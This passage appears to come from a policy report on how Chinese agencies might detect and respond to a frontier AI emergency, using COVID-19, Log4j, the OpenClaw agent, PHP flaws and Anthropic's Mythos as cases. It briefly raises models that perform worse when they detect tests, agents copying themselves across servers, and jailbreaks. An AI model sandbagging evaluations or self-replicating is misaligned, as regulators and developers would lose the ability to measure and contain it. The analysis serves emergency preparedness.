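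The tests might also miss the danger. Zhang and colleagues accept that thresholds work best for risks that developers can foresee and measure, and that companies auditing themselves may under-report. Version 3.0 of the framework points to a harder problem, since a model that performs worse when it detects a test could score below a threshold that it would otherwise cross. Thresholds would still be better than waiting for damage, but officials could not treat a score below the threshold as proof of safety.

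### Who would receive the alarm

Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and "relevant government authorities", but do not specify which ones. Western companies have been similarly vague. Anthropic's policy committed the company to notifying "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that needed stronger security.

If China adopted the proposal as written, the CAC would be the obvious agency to receive alarms, because the safety policies would be part of its registration files and companies register through its local offices. It also guides TC260's work, and Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the annual framework helps the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. An alarm would probably reach a provincial cyberspace office first, unless the new rules sent it straight to Beijing.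 That would be better, since few provinces are likely to have people who can judge whether a test result is alarming.

The CAC would need help to understand many of the alarms. CNCERT could advise on a model that had become good at hacking. Advice on a model that had become good at virology would be harder to find, because the National Health Commission leads on outbreaks and there would be no outbreak yet. TC260 could help to find the right experts. The drafters of its January 2026 guide on AI applications came from CNCERT, MEM's big data centre, the health commission's statistics centre, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. They may already know whom to call in one another's organisations, but none of them could take command on the committee's behalf.

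When the warning is sent would matter more than who receives it. Ideally, a developer would discover that a model had crossed a threshold during training or internal tests, when the Interim Measures do not yet apply. If the rules required a warning only at registration, the CAC might not find out until months after the developer did. Refusing to let the company offer the model to the public would probably be the CAC's most useful power at that stage, but it would not stop the company from running the model on its own servers.

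## How command moved from ministry to Party centre in the COVID-19 outbreak

China has not yet had a frontier AI emergency, so the best evidence of how its agencies behave before they know what they are facing comes from other emergencies. The first weeks of COVID-19 are the best-documented recent case. By 27 December 2019, a doctor in Wuhan suspected that a new pneumonia was infectious. The national leadership did not publicly make the disease a priority until 20 January 2020, 24 days later. Five days after that, it put a Party group under Li Keqiang, then premier, in charge of the response.

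### The reporting system built after SARS

During the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, the Chinese government waited more than two months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) and its own people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology that runs to the end of January 2020. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses*, by Lv, Luo and Duckett, shows that the government afterwards changed the balance of authority between Beijing and local governments, partly by trying to centralise the early reporting of infectious diseases.

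The result was a direct reporting system, which started in 2004. It cost 700 million yuan and linked every centre for disease control (CDC) and 98 per cent of medical institutions above county level, according to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*. Once a hospital entered a case on a computer, disease control staff at every level could see it, according to Echowall. Hospitals also had to telephone or fax a report of any serious infectious disease of unknown cause within two hours. The aim was to bypass local leaders who were reluctant to share bad news, according to a New York Times investigation republished by the NZ Herald.

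Officials had also recently practised responding to outbreaks. Yang (2026) writes that in July 2019 the National Health Commission, the health ministry, ran a national exercise simulating the arrival of an infectious disease from abroad. Before Wuhan hosted the World Military Games that year, Hubei ran its own exercise, whose scenarios included imported cases of MERS, another coronavirus disease.

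### What happened in Wuhan

On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a respiratory specialist, reported that three members of one family had the same unexplained pneumonia. She thought this was unlikely unless the disease was infectious, and her hospital told the district CDC. The same day, a genomics company phoned another Wuhan hospital to say that a patient's sample contained a new coronavirus. A second company, BGI Genomics, had sequenced the virus by 29 December. A source there later told the Chinese magazine Caixin that the company missed the virus's importance because it did not know that several patients were ill with it.

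The direct reporting system should have brought these signals together. The New York Times found that hospitals instead deferred to local health officials, who withheld case information from Beijing. On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission told hospitals to email it their figures within the hour. The same day, a joint team from the Hubei and Wuhan CDCs concluded that there were no clusters of cases, even though several members of one family were infected. Good Authority, a political science website, argues that China CDC's experts would probably have recognised human-to-human transmission earlier if they had seen the team's report or talked to infectious disease doctors at the main hospitals.

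Beijing soon learned of the outbreak, however. Someone leaked Wuhan's notice online within 12 minutes, and on 31 December the city alerted the National Health Commission and China CDC. The commission sent officials and experts there that day, and on 1 January it set up a leading group under its director, Ma Xiaowei. A lack of reports alone cannot explain the delay after that.

Local officials discouraged people from talking about the disease. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his former classmates. The provincial health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy existing ones. The central government's National Health Commission also reportedly issued a directive on 3 January, telling institutions not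 to publish anything about the disease and laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutions.

The city issued no updates while its people's congress met from 6 to 10 January. During the provincial congress, from 12 to 17 January, it published daily bulletins with no new infections. The official total had also fallen from 59 on 5 January to 41 on 11 January, partly because the first figure counted unexplained pneumonia and the second counted cases that officials attributed to the new virus. But anyone reading the bulletins would have thought the outbreak was shrinking.

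The National Health Commission was growing more worried than its public statements suggested. On 13 January it advised Hubei and Wuhan to reduce crowded gatherings, and the next day it held a closed call telling officials across the country to prepare. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response* records that health officials on the call warned of a major public health event, the same day WHO was reporting no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. Also on 14 January, a standing commission of ministers and other leaders under Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan launched a public hygiene campaign that did not name the virus, according to the University of Glasgow's *China’s Mid-January 2020 ‘Patriotic Health Campaign’*.

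The advice about gatherings had limited effect. On 18 January more than 40,000 households in one Wuhan neighbourhood held their annual banquet. The mayor, Zhou Xianwang, later said it went ahead because the virus was judged to spread only to a limited extent between people.

### From the health ministry to the Party centre

That judgement was overturned within two days. The National Health Commission's third team of experts reached Wuhan on 18 January, led by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor who had become famous during SARS. In the middle of the night on 19 January, the team determined that the virus was spreading between people, and it briefed the State Council the next morning. By that evening, Zhong had announced the finding, and Xi Jinping had ordered Party committees and governments at every level to put people's lives and health first.

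Zhong, Liu and Christensen describe in *Coordination for Contingency in Centralized Regimes* how one coordinating body was then added to another. One of the three worked on the response among the commission's policy experts, and they interviewed ten officials and specialists. The dates in this table come from their study and two official chronologies, the State Council Information Office's *Fighting Covid-19* (2020) and Xinhua's *China publishes timeline on COVID-19 information sharing, int'l cooperation* (2020).

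| Date | Body | Senior figure | Whom it coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Health commission's first working group in Wuhan | Commission officials and specialists | Advised the city and province |
| 1 January | Health commission's leading group | Ma Xiaowei, health minister | Civilian and military health bodies |
| 20 January | State Council's joint mechanism | Sun Chunlan, vice-premier | 32 departments and the military |
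| 25 January | Party's central leading group | Li Keqiang, premier | The whole national response |
| 27 January | Central steering group arrives in Wuhan | Sun Chunlan | Officials in Wuhan and Hubei |

China set up the joint mechanism because the health commission's leading group could not coordinate anyone outside the health system. The mechanism had nine working groups, each led by an official from the relevant ministry. China had first used such a mechanism against swine flu in 2009, which probably helped the ministries start quickly.

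On 22 January, Xi ordered tight restrictions on leaving Wuhan. At about 2 a.m. the next day, the city announced that its airport and railway stations would close to departing passengers at 10 a.m. That afternoon, the Ministry of Transport told the rest of the country to stop passenger traffic into the city by road and water. The mayor estimated that 5 million people had already left. Zhejiang, Guangdong and Hunan raised their emergency response to the highest level on 23 January. Hubei, where the outbreak had started, followed a day later.

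On 25 January the Politburo Standing Committee created the central leading group and decided to send a steering group to Hubei. Wang Huning, another member of the Standing Committee, became Li's deputy, according to China's State Council. The Zhengzhou Daily (2020) did not list the health minister among the members at the group's first meeting. It did list Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, who now oversee the CAC and MOST, and Zhao Kezhi, then minister of public security. The response now involved policing, propaganda and foreign relations as well as medicine, and the health ministry was one participant among many.

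Resources then moved quickly. On 24 January, provinces and the armed forces began sending medical teams to Hubei, eventually 346 of them with about 43,500 staff. Some 40,000 construction workers built two hospitals, with 2,600 beds in total, in ten and twelve days. In February the government assigned 19 provinces to help 16 Hubei cities outside Wuhan. According to the official account, the supply of N95 masks exceeded Hubei's needs by 5 February, and the supply of protective suits did so by 11 February.

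The steering group had authority over local officials that the health commission's experts had lacked. On 10 February it questioned a deputy mayor of Wuhan and others about delays in moving critically ill patients, and told them to apologise to each patient. Three days later the Party removed the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan. Both replacements had experience in the political and legal system, which includes the police, according to the East Asian Institute's *Politics of China's COVID-19 Crisis Management* (2020).

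### Why officials waited

The State Council Information Office writes that China acted immediately and that Xi was in command from the very beginning. It says he gave instructions about the outbreak at a Standing Committee meeting on 7 January. The Congressional Research Service found that news reports at the time did not mention the outbreak as a subject of that meeting, and the public first learned of his instructions in mid-February. *People's Daily*, which officials read for signs of what the leadership wants, did not mention the epidemic until 21 January. Xi may well have raised the outbreak on 7 January, but a private instruction would have done little to show county officials or hospital directors that priorities had changed.

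The official account is stronger on the science. China CDC isolated the virus by 7 January, 11 days after Zhang Jixian's report, and Wuhan had test kits by 10 January. A new disease is also hard to recognise in winter, when hospitals are full of pneumonia patients, and even the most advanced warning systems elsewhere can be slow, as *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* points out.

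But the scientists' progress makes the rest of the delay harder to excuse. Dali Yang's book *Wuhan* blames political structure, bureaucratic process and cognitive bias for blocking the flow of information, according to a review by Ran. *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which Yang drew from the book, describes local and national teams that were often at odds. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health policy, also concludes that China mishandled the crisis despite a seemingly well-designed system, and that decisive containment began only after 20 January.

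Much of the problem was that doctors and officials waited for permission to share information. On 27 January Mayor Zhou admitted on national television that the city had not disclosed information in time, and said that the law on infectious diseases required it to get approval from above first. He had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, and it remains unclear who decided to withhold what. Still, his explanation fits the rest of the evidence. Doctors waited for approval from their hospitals, hospitals waited for local health officials, and the city waited for Beijing. The direct reporting system allowed people to bypass all of these levels but could not protect those who did.

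Beijing treated the outbreak as a local matter. A report in the Zhengzhou Evening News (January 2020) explains that the health commission worked with Hubei and Wuhan on the principle of territorial management, which makes each locality responsible for emergencies that happen there. The commission could advise Wuhan against crowds, but the banquet suggests that such advice had little effect while local leaders still thought the risk was small. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict roughly this pattern until the top leaders intervene.

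Zhong and colleagues judge the later mobilisation highly effective at stopping the epidemic, though they had no data on how the coordinating groups worked internally. They add that strong central command may have discouraged local officials, who reach the scene first, from acting while the epidemic was still small. The law and the national plan already provided for a national public health command headquarters, but the bodies that ran the response were temporary, which makes it harder for officials to remember and learn from what they did.

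### What carries over to AI

The lesson that applies most readily to AI is that a reporting deadline does little if people are afraid to report in the first place. The CAC's 2025 reporting rules are weaker than the disease rules in one respect: most AI companies report first to their province, whereas hospitals were meant to report directly to Beijing. An engineer who suspects that a model is copying itself may also have to convince a manager first, and the manager may worry about embarrassing the local government that helped pay for the data centre.

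The response to an AI emergency would probably also move through the same sequence of bodies. If the emergency began on computer networks, the CAC would act much as the health commission did, sending experts, setting up its own group and advising the province. Once the harm spread beyond networks, the top leaders would probably put a temporary body above the CAC, led by a vice-premier or a member of the Standing Committee. The CAC might reach the top leaders faster than the health commission did, because Cai Qi sits on the Standing Committee, while Sun Chunlan, the vice-premier responsible for health in 2020, did not.

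The trigger for this change in an AI emergency is much less clear. In 2020 it was a single finding by Zhong Nanshan, a doctor whom both the leadership and the public trusted, that the virus spread between people. AI has no equivalent finding that everyone would recognise as the point of no return. Experts might disagree for days about whether a model had escaped, was under a hacker's control or was simply faulty, and China has no AI scientist with Zhong's public standing in emergencies.

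Health officials had tools that AI officials lack. The National Health Commission was clearly the lead ministry at the start. Its laboratories could identify the virus, and from 15 January it had a published protocol for diagnosing the disease, so hospitals could begin to count cases by the same criteria. When the State Council gave the disease a legal classification on 20 January, officials gained the power to quarantine people. An AI incident may have no obvious lead ministry and no agreed test, and no legal category would let officials quarantine a model. But if someone used AI to help start an outbreak, the health system would respond to it as a disease.

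Speed is the other big difference. The 24-day delay was harmful even with a virus that needed people to carry it from city to city. An AI agent could copy itself to servers in several provinces in minutes, and closing a railway station would not contain it. Fast mobilisation would also help less. China had enough medical staff to send tens of thousands to Hubei, but it has far fewer people who can investigate a frontier model.

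Officials responding to an AI emergency would have some advantages over those who responded to COVID-19 in 2020. Only a small number of Chinese companies develop the most capable models, so a duty officer could phone all of them in a morning. Server logs can also show when a model began to misbehave, if nobody deletes them. Until officials gather this information, though, each company might see only its own part of the problem, as BGI did when it sequenced the virus from a single patient.

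## Warnings about software flaws and AI agents: Log4j in 2021 and OpenClaw in 2026

In Wuhan, the worst delays came after a doctor had reported the disease. Two software cases show an earlier stage, when somebody first notices a danger and decides whom to tell. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a tool used in software worldwide, and told its American maintainers. China's industry ministry, MIIT, heard about it 15 days later from somebody else. In early 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw was spreading openly through Chinese homes and offices, so nobody had to alert the authorities. At least four official bodies warned about it, but none appears to have been in charge of the others.

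Log4j and OpenClaw are useful cases because the agencies involved are largely the ones that would have to notice a frontier AI emergency, although neither case was one.

### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

Programmers use Log4j to record what their software does. The flaw let an attacker remotely take complete control of a vulnerable system. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Apache released a fix on 6 December, but attackers had probably started exploiting the flaw by then, according to SecurityWeek.

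MIIT did not receive a report of the Log4j flaw until 9 December, when one came from a third party, according to Tech Newsday's *Alibaba Cloud Suspended In China Due To Failure In Reporting Log4j Flaw* (2021). By then the fix had been out for three days. TechNode's *Regulator suspends cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) reported that on 22 December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber threat information, after which it would reassess the company.

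Chen had followed normal practice. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker first, as the South China Morning Post noted at the time, because the maker is normally the one who can write the fix. But in July 2021 the CAC, the police ministry (MPS) and MIIT had jointly issued new rules on software flaws, which took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso 2023), a study of how China collects software flaws, explains that companies must report a flaw to MIIT within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw, and they may not publish details before a fix is ready unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT.

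It is less clear that Alibaba Cloud broke these rules, because Log4j was Apache's product. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty as covering products a company uses as well as those it makes. Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* describes it as a duty to report flaws in a company's own software. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, wrote only that the law "encourages" companies to tell the government first. According to Pandaily's *Serious Vulnerability Leads to Suspension for Alibaba Cloud*, MIIT complained that the company had failed to support the ministry's work on threats and flaws effectively. That sounds more like disappointment with a partner than a finding that the company had broken the law.

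The penalty was mild, but it made clear to other companies that the government expects to hear early, and they may well report to MIIT faster as a result. The case also shows how much the ministry depended on companies to report flaws. For 15 days a large Chinese company knew about one of the most serious flaws in years, and MIIT apparently had no other way of finding out.

An AI company could face a similar choice. If its engineers saw a foreign open model doing something alarming on their servers, they might contact the model's developer first, because the developer would know most about it. The 2021 rules would not clearly require them to report it to MIIT as well, because the rules cover flaws in network products, and a model can behave dangerously without any flaw in its code.

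### Where a report goes after it reaches MIIT

MIIT collects reports of software flaws on its NVDB platform. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau runs the platform, and four research and testing centres, including CAICT, help oversee it. The platform does not publish the flaws it receives, but the 2021 rules require it to share them with CNCERT, the technical team under the internet regulator (CAC), and with a notification centre under the police ministry (MPS).

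The MSS learns of flaws less directly. CNCERT shares its own database of flaws with partner organisations, and Cary and Del Rosso found that one of these was the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. The same bureau oversees a separate database and recruits private security companies to contribute to it. By 2023 there were 151 of these companies. From the conditions of membership, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that they employed at least 1,190 researchers and gave the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical.

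American researchers believe that the MSS uses some of these flaws to attack other countries' computers. The USCC, a commission of the US Congress, reached that conclusion in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical signs that the ministry's database had delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them. Microsoft later linked a rise in Chinese groups' use of undisclosed flaws to the 2021 rules, and The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that Beijing was probably stockpiling them. Cary and Del Rosso agree with the general argument but point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

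If they are right, the MSS would sometimes have a reason to keep quiet in an emergency. Suppose AI agents were breaking into power companies through a flaw that the ministry was also using abroad. A public warning would help the power companies, but the MSS would lose a tool. The other agencies might not know about this conflict of interest.

Reports also seem not to reach manufacturers. CNCERT's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery and power stations. In 2022, the first full year of the new rules, it published ten. Cary and Del Rosso infer that MIIT was not passing reports on to the manufacturers, since CNCERT would have published the flaws once the manufacturers had fixed them. At least one foreign company told them that it was reporting the flaws it discovered to the ministry but hearing nothing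 about those that others had found in its products. This evidence is thin, but it concerns the equipment that an AI-driven attack on a power grid would most likely target.

Cary and Del Rosso identified 103 companies on the membership lists of MIIT's platform, and 48 of them also contributed to the MSS's database. An engineer at one of those 48 might know more than an official in either ministry about what both had heard.

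When Cary and Del Rosso wrote, MIIT's platform was also available only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Beijing time. A large company would presumably have a number to call at night, but a small one might wait until morning.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, introduced in November 2025. It can control a computer to carry out its owner's instructions, so it needs wide access to files, accounts and the internet. It drew 2 million visitors in one week, according to StratNews Global's *China flags OpenClaw's security risks*. People in China called it the "lobster", after its icon. Science and Technology Daily's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) reported that asking whether someone had "raised lobsters" had become a way to make conversation. Gordon's *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026) reported that by March people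 were queuing with their laptops to get it installed.

Chinese authorities responded with a series of warnings and restrictions:

- On 5 February, MIIT's platform warned that attackers could take over an agent that ran continuously, made its own decisions and had access to outside systems. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were already renting out servers to run OpenClaw, according to CGTN (2026). The ministry did not ban it, but told organisations to check which of their systems were exposed to the internet and to tighten access.
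- On 10 March, CNCERT warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak and that improper use had already caused serious problems, according to Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*. It recommended keeping full logs and installing plugins only from trusted sources, CGTN (2026) reported.
- By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) added that several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that it could be checked and perhaps removed. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*.
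- Also on 11 March, MIIT's platform issued "six dos and six don'ts" for using OpenClaw in offices, IT departments and financial trading, and as a personal assistant, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).
- In the same week, the central bank gave a separate warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.
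- On 13 March, Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, reported a warning from the police ministry's notification centre that many copies were directly exposed to the internet. A notice for industry with the same date came from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, one of the four centres that oversee MIIT's platform, according to GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026).
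- On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published joint guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, as Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reported. They advised ordinary users to run OpenClaw on a separate device or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer kept apart from the real one, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026).

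It is unclear whether the MSS also issued a public warning.

The agencies gave fairly consistent technical advice. They worried about agents that were open to the internet or had more access than they needed. They differed mainly in how strict they were. A private company that followed MIIT's advice could keep using OpenClaw, but an employee of a state bank could not install it at work. The stricter rule for state banks is reasonable because they have more to lose.

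Beijing warned about OpenClaw, but some local governments promoted it. Shenzhen and Wuxi offered subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw, according to *China rushes to contain OpenClaw as AI adoption craze collides with security* (2026), and Science and Technology Daily reported that Hefei also had a policy to support its use.

MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the bodies that issued the warnings as technical units affiliated with the central authorities. Such units can tell people how to configure an agent, but they cannot make a city withdraw a subsidy. Even their parent ministries rank no higher than a province. Someone at the level of the State Council or the Party centre would have had to settle the contradiction between the warnings and the subsidies, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

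There is also no public sign of who, if anyone, coordinated the warnings. Several came out between 10 and 13 March, perhaps because a senior official asked for them or because the agencies followed CNCERT's example. The only joint document, the guidelines of 22 March, came out 45 days after MIIT's first warning, and neither MIIT nor the police co-signed it.

No agency appears to have ordered a general halt. The authorities could have started with the three big cloud companies, though this would not have stopped copies on people's own laptops. They probably did not want a halt, because the government was trying to spread AI through the economy and OpenClaw was doing so faster than most official programmes. The case is therefore not evidence that agencies would hesitate to stop a more dangerous agent. But it suggests that their first instinct is to treat an AI agent as insecure software whose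 users need better settings, rather than as a system that might become dangerous by itself.

Only one measure went beyond advice, and it applied to the state's own offices. An agency or state bank needs no new legal power to order its staff to remove a program, and it probably knows most of the computers they use. Officials could do the same quickly in an emergency, but they would take longer to reach agents on private laptops and rented servers.

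### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more urgent test came seven months later, on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws. An attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password. *PHP安全漏洞曝光后 黑客攻击激增* (袁, 2026) reports that researchers at Calif, an American security company, and at Wiz, which belongs to Google's parent company, found them with the help of AI models. They had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to *PHP存在严重安全漏洞 多国机构网站临时下线* (张, 2026).

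Details leaked before the fixes were ready. Matthew Prince, head of the American internet company Cloudflare, said there were thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws ten hours before the news became public and tens of thousands 45 minutes after it. Within two hours there were hundreds of thousands. These were attempts, not successful break-ins, but they show how little time defenders had.

The PHP fixes came out at 10 p.m. Beijing time on 21 October (3 a.m. on 22 October in New Zealand), according to Xinhua's *New Zealand cyber agency urges immediate patching against PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Tencent Cloud, a Chinese company, was the first to react in public. By 11.13 that night it had told its customers to check their systems, according to 每日经济新闻's *腾讯云发布PHP“php2shell”远程代码执行漏洞风险通告* (2026).

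The government's warnings came the next afternoon. At 2.26 p.m., 每日经济新闻's *工信部NVDB发布关于防范PHP远程代码执行超危漏洞的风险提示* (2026) carried the warning from MIIT's platform. The warning from the police ministry's notification centre, 国家网络安全通报中心's *PHP远程代码执行高危漏洞预警* (2026), appeared on a news site at 5.07 p.m. The agencies may have published their warnings somewhat earlier than the news sites, and they may have called the operators of important systems during the night. But a website owner who relied on these public warnings would have learned of the flaw more than 16 hours after the fix was released.

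Both agencies told people to update PHP, but their notices differed. MIIT also explained what to do if they couldn't update immediately, such as restricting access to a site or taking it offline temporarily. It listed PHP 8.1 and everything older among the affected versions. The police centre's wording, "8.1以前版本", could be read as covering only versions older than 8.1, so someone running 8.1 who saw only that notice might have thought their site was safe. Neither agency ordered websites to shut down, and it is unclear whether CNCERT issued its own public warning.

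Neither notice mentioned that AI models had helped to find the flaws. Website owners had to install the same update either way, but the omission matters more to an agency trying to anticipate future threats, which could easily miss the trend if it files each flaw separately. Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, expected AI models to keep finding flaws like these in widely used software. He called for developers, researchers, service providers and governments to agree on a faster way of responding together.

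MIIT had already issued the same kind of notice about an American AI product. In July 2026, according to 每日经济新闻, the ministry warned that a security backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, posed a serious risk, and it advised users to check their systems at once.

### Many channels, no complete picture

Several warning channels probably catch more problems than one. With Log4j, MIIT relied on a single company to report the flaw, and when the company did not, a third party eventually did. With OpenClaw, the central bank could warn banks and the industrial security centre could warn factories, and each knew its own audience. With PHP, Tencent Cloud warned its customers about 15 hours before MIIT's warning appeared in the news.

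Each channel also collects only part of the evidence. Suppose hackers took over thousands of OpenClaw agents and used them to attack Chinese companies. The central bank might hear about a few strange payments, the industrial security centre about a stopped production line, and the police about some stolen passwords. CNCERT might see a rise in malicious traffic. None of these would look like a national emergency by itself. It is unclear from the warnings of March 2026 whether anyone was responsible for combining such reports.

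The CAC could issue a warning based on the incident reports it receives, but most of those would arrive only after some damage had occurred. MIIT was quicker in both of the 2026 cases. It warned about OpenClaw nearly five weeks before CNCERT did, and its PHP warning appeared in the news before the police ministry's. If an AI agent caused an emergency, MIIT might well be the first agency to warn of it, and would then have to hand the lead to the CAC just as the harm began to spread.

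The agencies may work together better than their public notices show. MIIT has to share flaw reports with CNCERT and the police, and officials could have been discussing OpenClaw every day without announcing it. The agencies were also under little pressure to choose a lead agency, because no one had to decide within hours whether to shut anything down.

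## How Chinese agencies responded to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Those organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Chinese agencies could neither inspect nor switch off the American model. OpenClaw and PHP were already running in China when officials warned about them, so a ministry could at least tell people to change a setting or install an update. Over the months after Mythos's release, Chinese agencies announced tests, guidelines and warnings, but none publicly took charge of the response.

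Mythos alarmed governments because it could carry out a long cyberattack by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had finished it. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and that on 7 May the company offered vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions.

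In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that such models could change cyber operations within months. By mid-September reports of software flaws had reached record levels, but cyberattacks had not risen in proportion, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

Another reason for China to worry was that American defenders could search their systems with Mythos and Chinese defenders could not. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a government that promoted open AI to the world but privately feared a closed model it could not access.

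### Guidelines and tests in May

Chinese agencies took several steps in May, though it is hard to tell which ones Mythos prompted. By 6 May the CAC had renewed its campaign against what it called "chaos" in AI applications. The four-month campaign now also covered data poisoning and security threats from AI agents, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). The CAC had run a similar campaign the year before and would probably have run this one without Mythos.

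On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued guidelines on AI agents, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from a state research centre for industrial control security. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times.

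The three agencies also proposed a way to share information and give early warning about agents' supply chains (the data, models, software and services they depend on). This could help with the problem OpenClaw exposed, that several bodies each saw only part of the danger. But the wording quoted in September by *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026), an Economic Daily report, only commits the agencies to "explore" such a mechanism, and the report does not mention who would run it. Neither the police nor the MSS signed the guidelines, although both would want to know quickly if someone had tampered with an agent used by a power company.

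Ten days later, CNCERT announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI. Several agencies guided it, including the CAC and at least one ministry, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity testing* (2026). Digital Policy Alert lists the initiative as a testing requirement for AI developers that is still under deliberation, so companies may not have had to take part.

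Of the steps in May, this one could help an emergency response the most, because regular testing would give CNCERT's engineers practice with frontier models before an emergency. But they would learn much less from checking whether an AI product leaks passwords than from measuring how well a model can hack into a power company.

### Companies and MIIT's institutes

Companies responded to Mythos most directly. On 24 June the security firm 360 said it had developed a domestic equivalent, and described the American model as a strategic capability that China could not do without, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The firm's founder, Zhou Hongyi, told Global Times that without a new approach China would face a second period of "one-way transparency", in which others could see the flaws in its systems before it did. He expected attacks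 on critical infrastructure to become frequent over the next few years. Zhou sells security products, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but Mythos made his case much stronger than usual.

At the same conference, security firms, makers of domestic computer technology and operators of critical infrastructure launched a cooperation plan called Rock Shield (磐石之盾). Its members work in fields including chips, operating systems, databases and cloud computing. Global Times compared the plan to Project Glasswing, which it described as coordinated by the American government, but named no Chinese agency as Rock Shield's coordinator. Some of the infrastructure operators may well be state-owned, so officials could have encouraged the plan privately.

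Zhao Zhiguo, MIIT's former chief engineer, explained to the conference why agents make emergencies harder to handle. A fault used to be a technical failure, he said, but an agent that makes its own decisions can also act in ways nobody intended. As agents spread through manufacturing, finance and energy, one weakness could quickly set off a chain reaction across networks and industries. He proposed standards, grading and certification, which are all measures to take before an emergency.

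On 13 July, MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which had warned industry about OpenClaw in March, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Applications were due the next day, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standard platform to show compliance.

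The benchmark would assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It would cover 31 risks in five categories. Companies already test for 31 risks when they register a model with the CAC, so the centre probably started from that list. Automated stress tests would look for data leaks, false answers and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, which a hacker might use to get help with an attack. But none of the six areas directly measures a model's hacking ability, and Mythos's hacking ability was the reason for the alarm.

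CAICT, another MIIT institute, also invited companies to register for its first AI safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The institute had published research on AI safety the previous November. MIIT therefore had two institutes testing AI safety while CNCERT, under the CAC, was preparing its own tests. An AI company might have to answer similar questions three times. That would be tolerable if the testers shared their results, but there is no public evidence that they had agreed to.

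### Xi's speech in July

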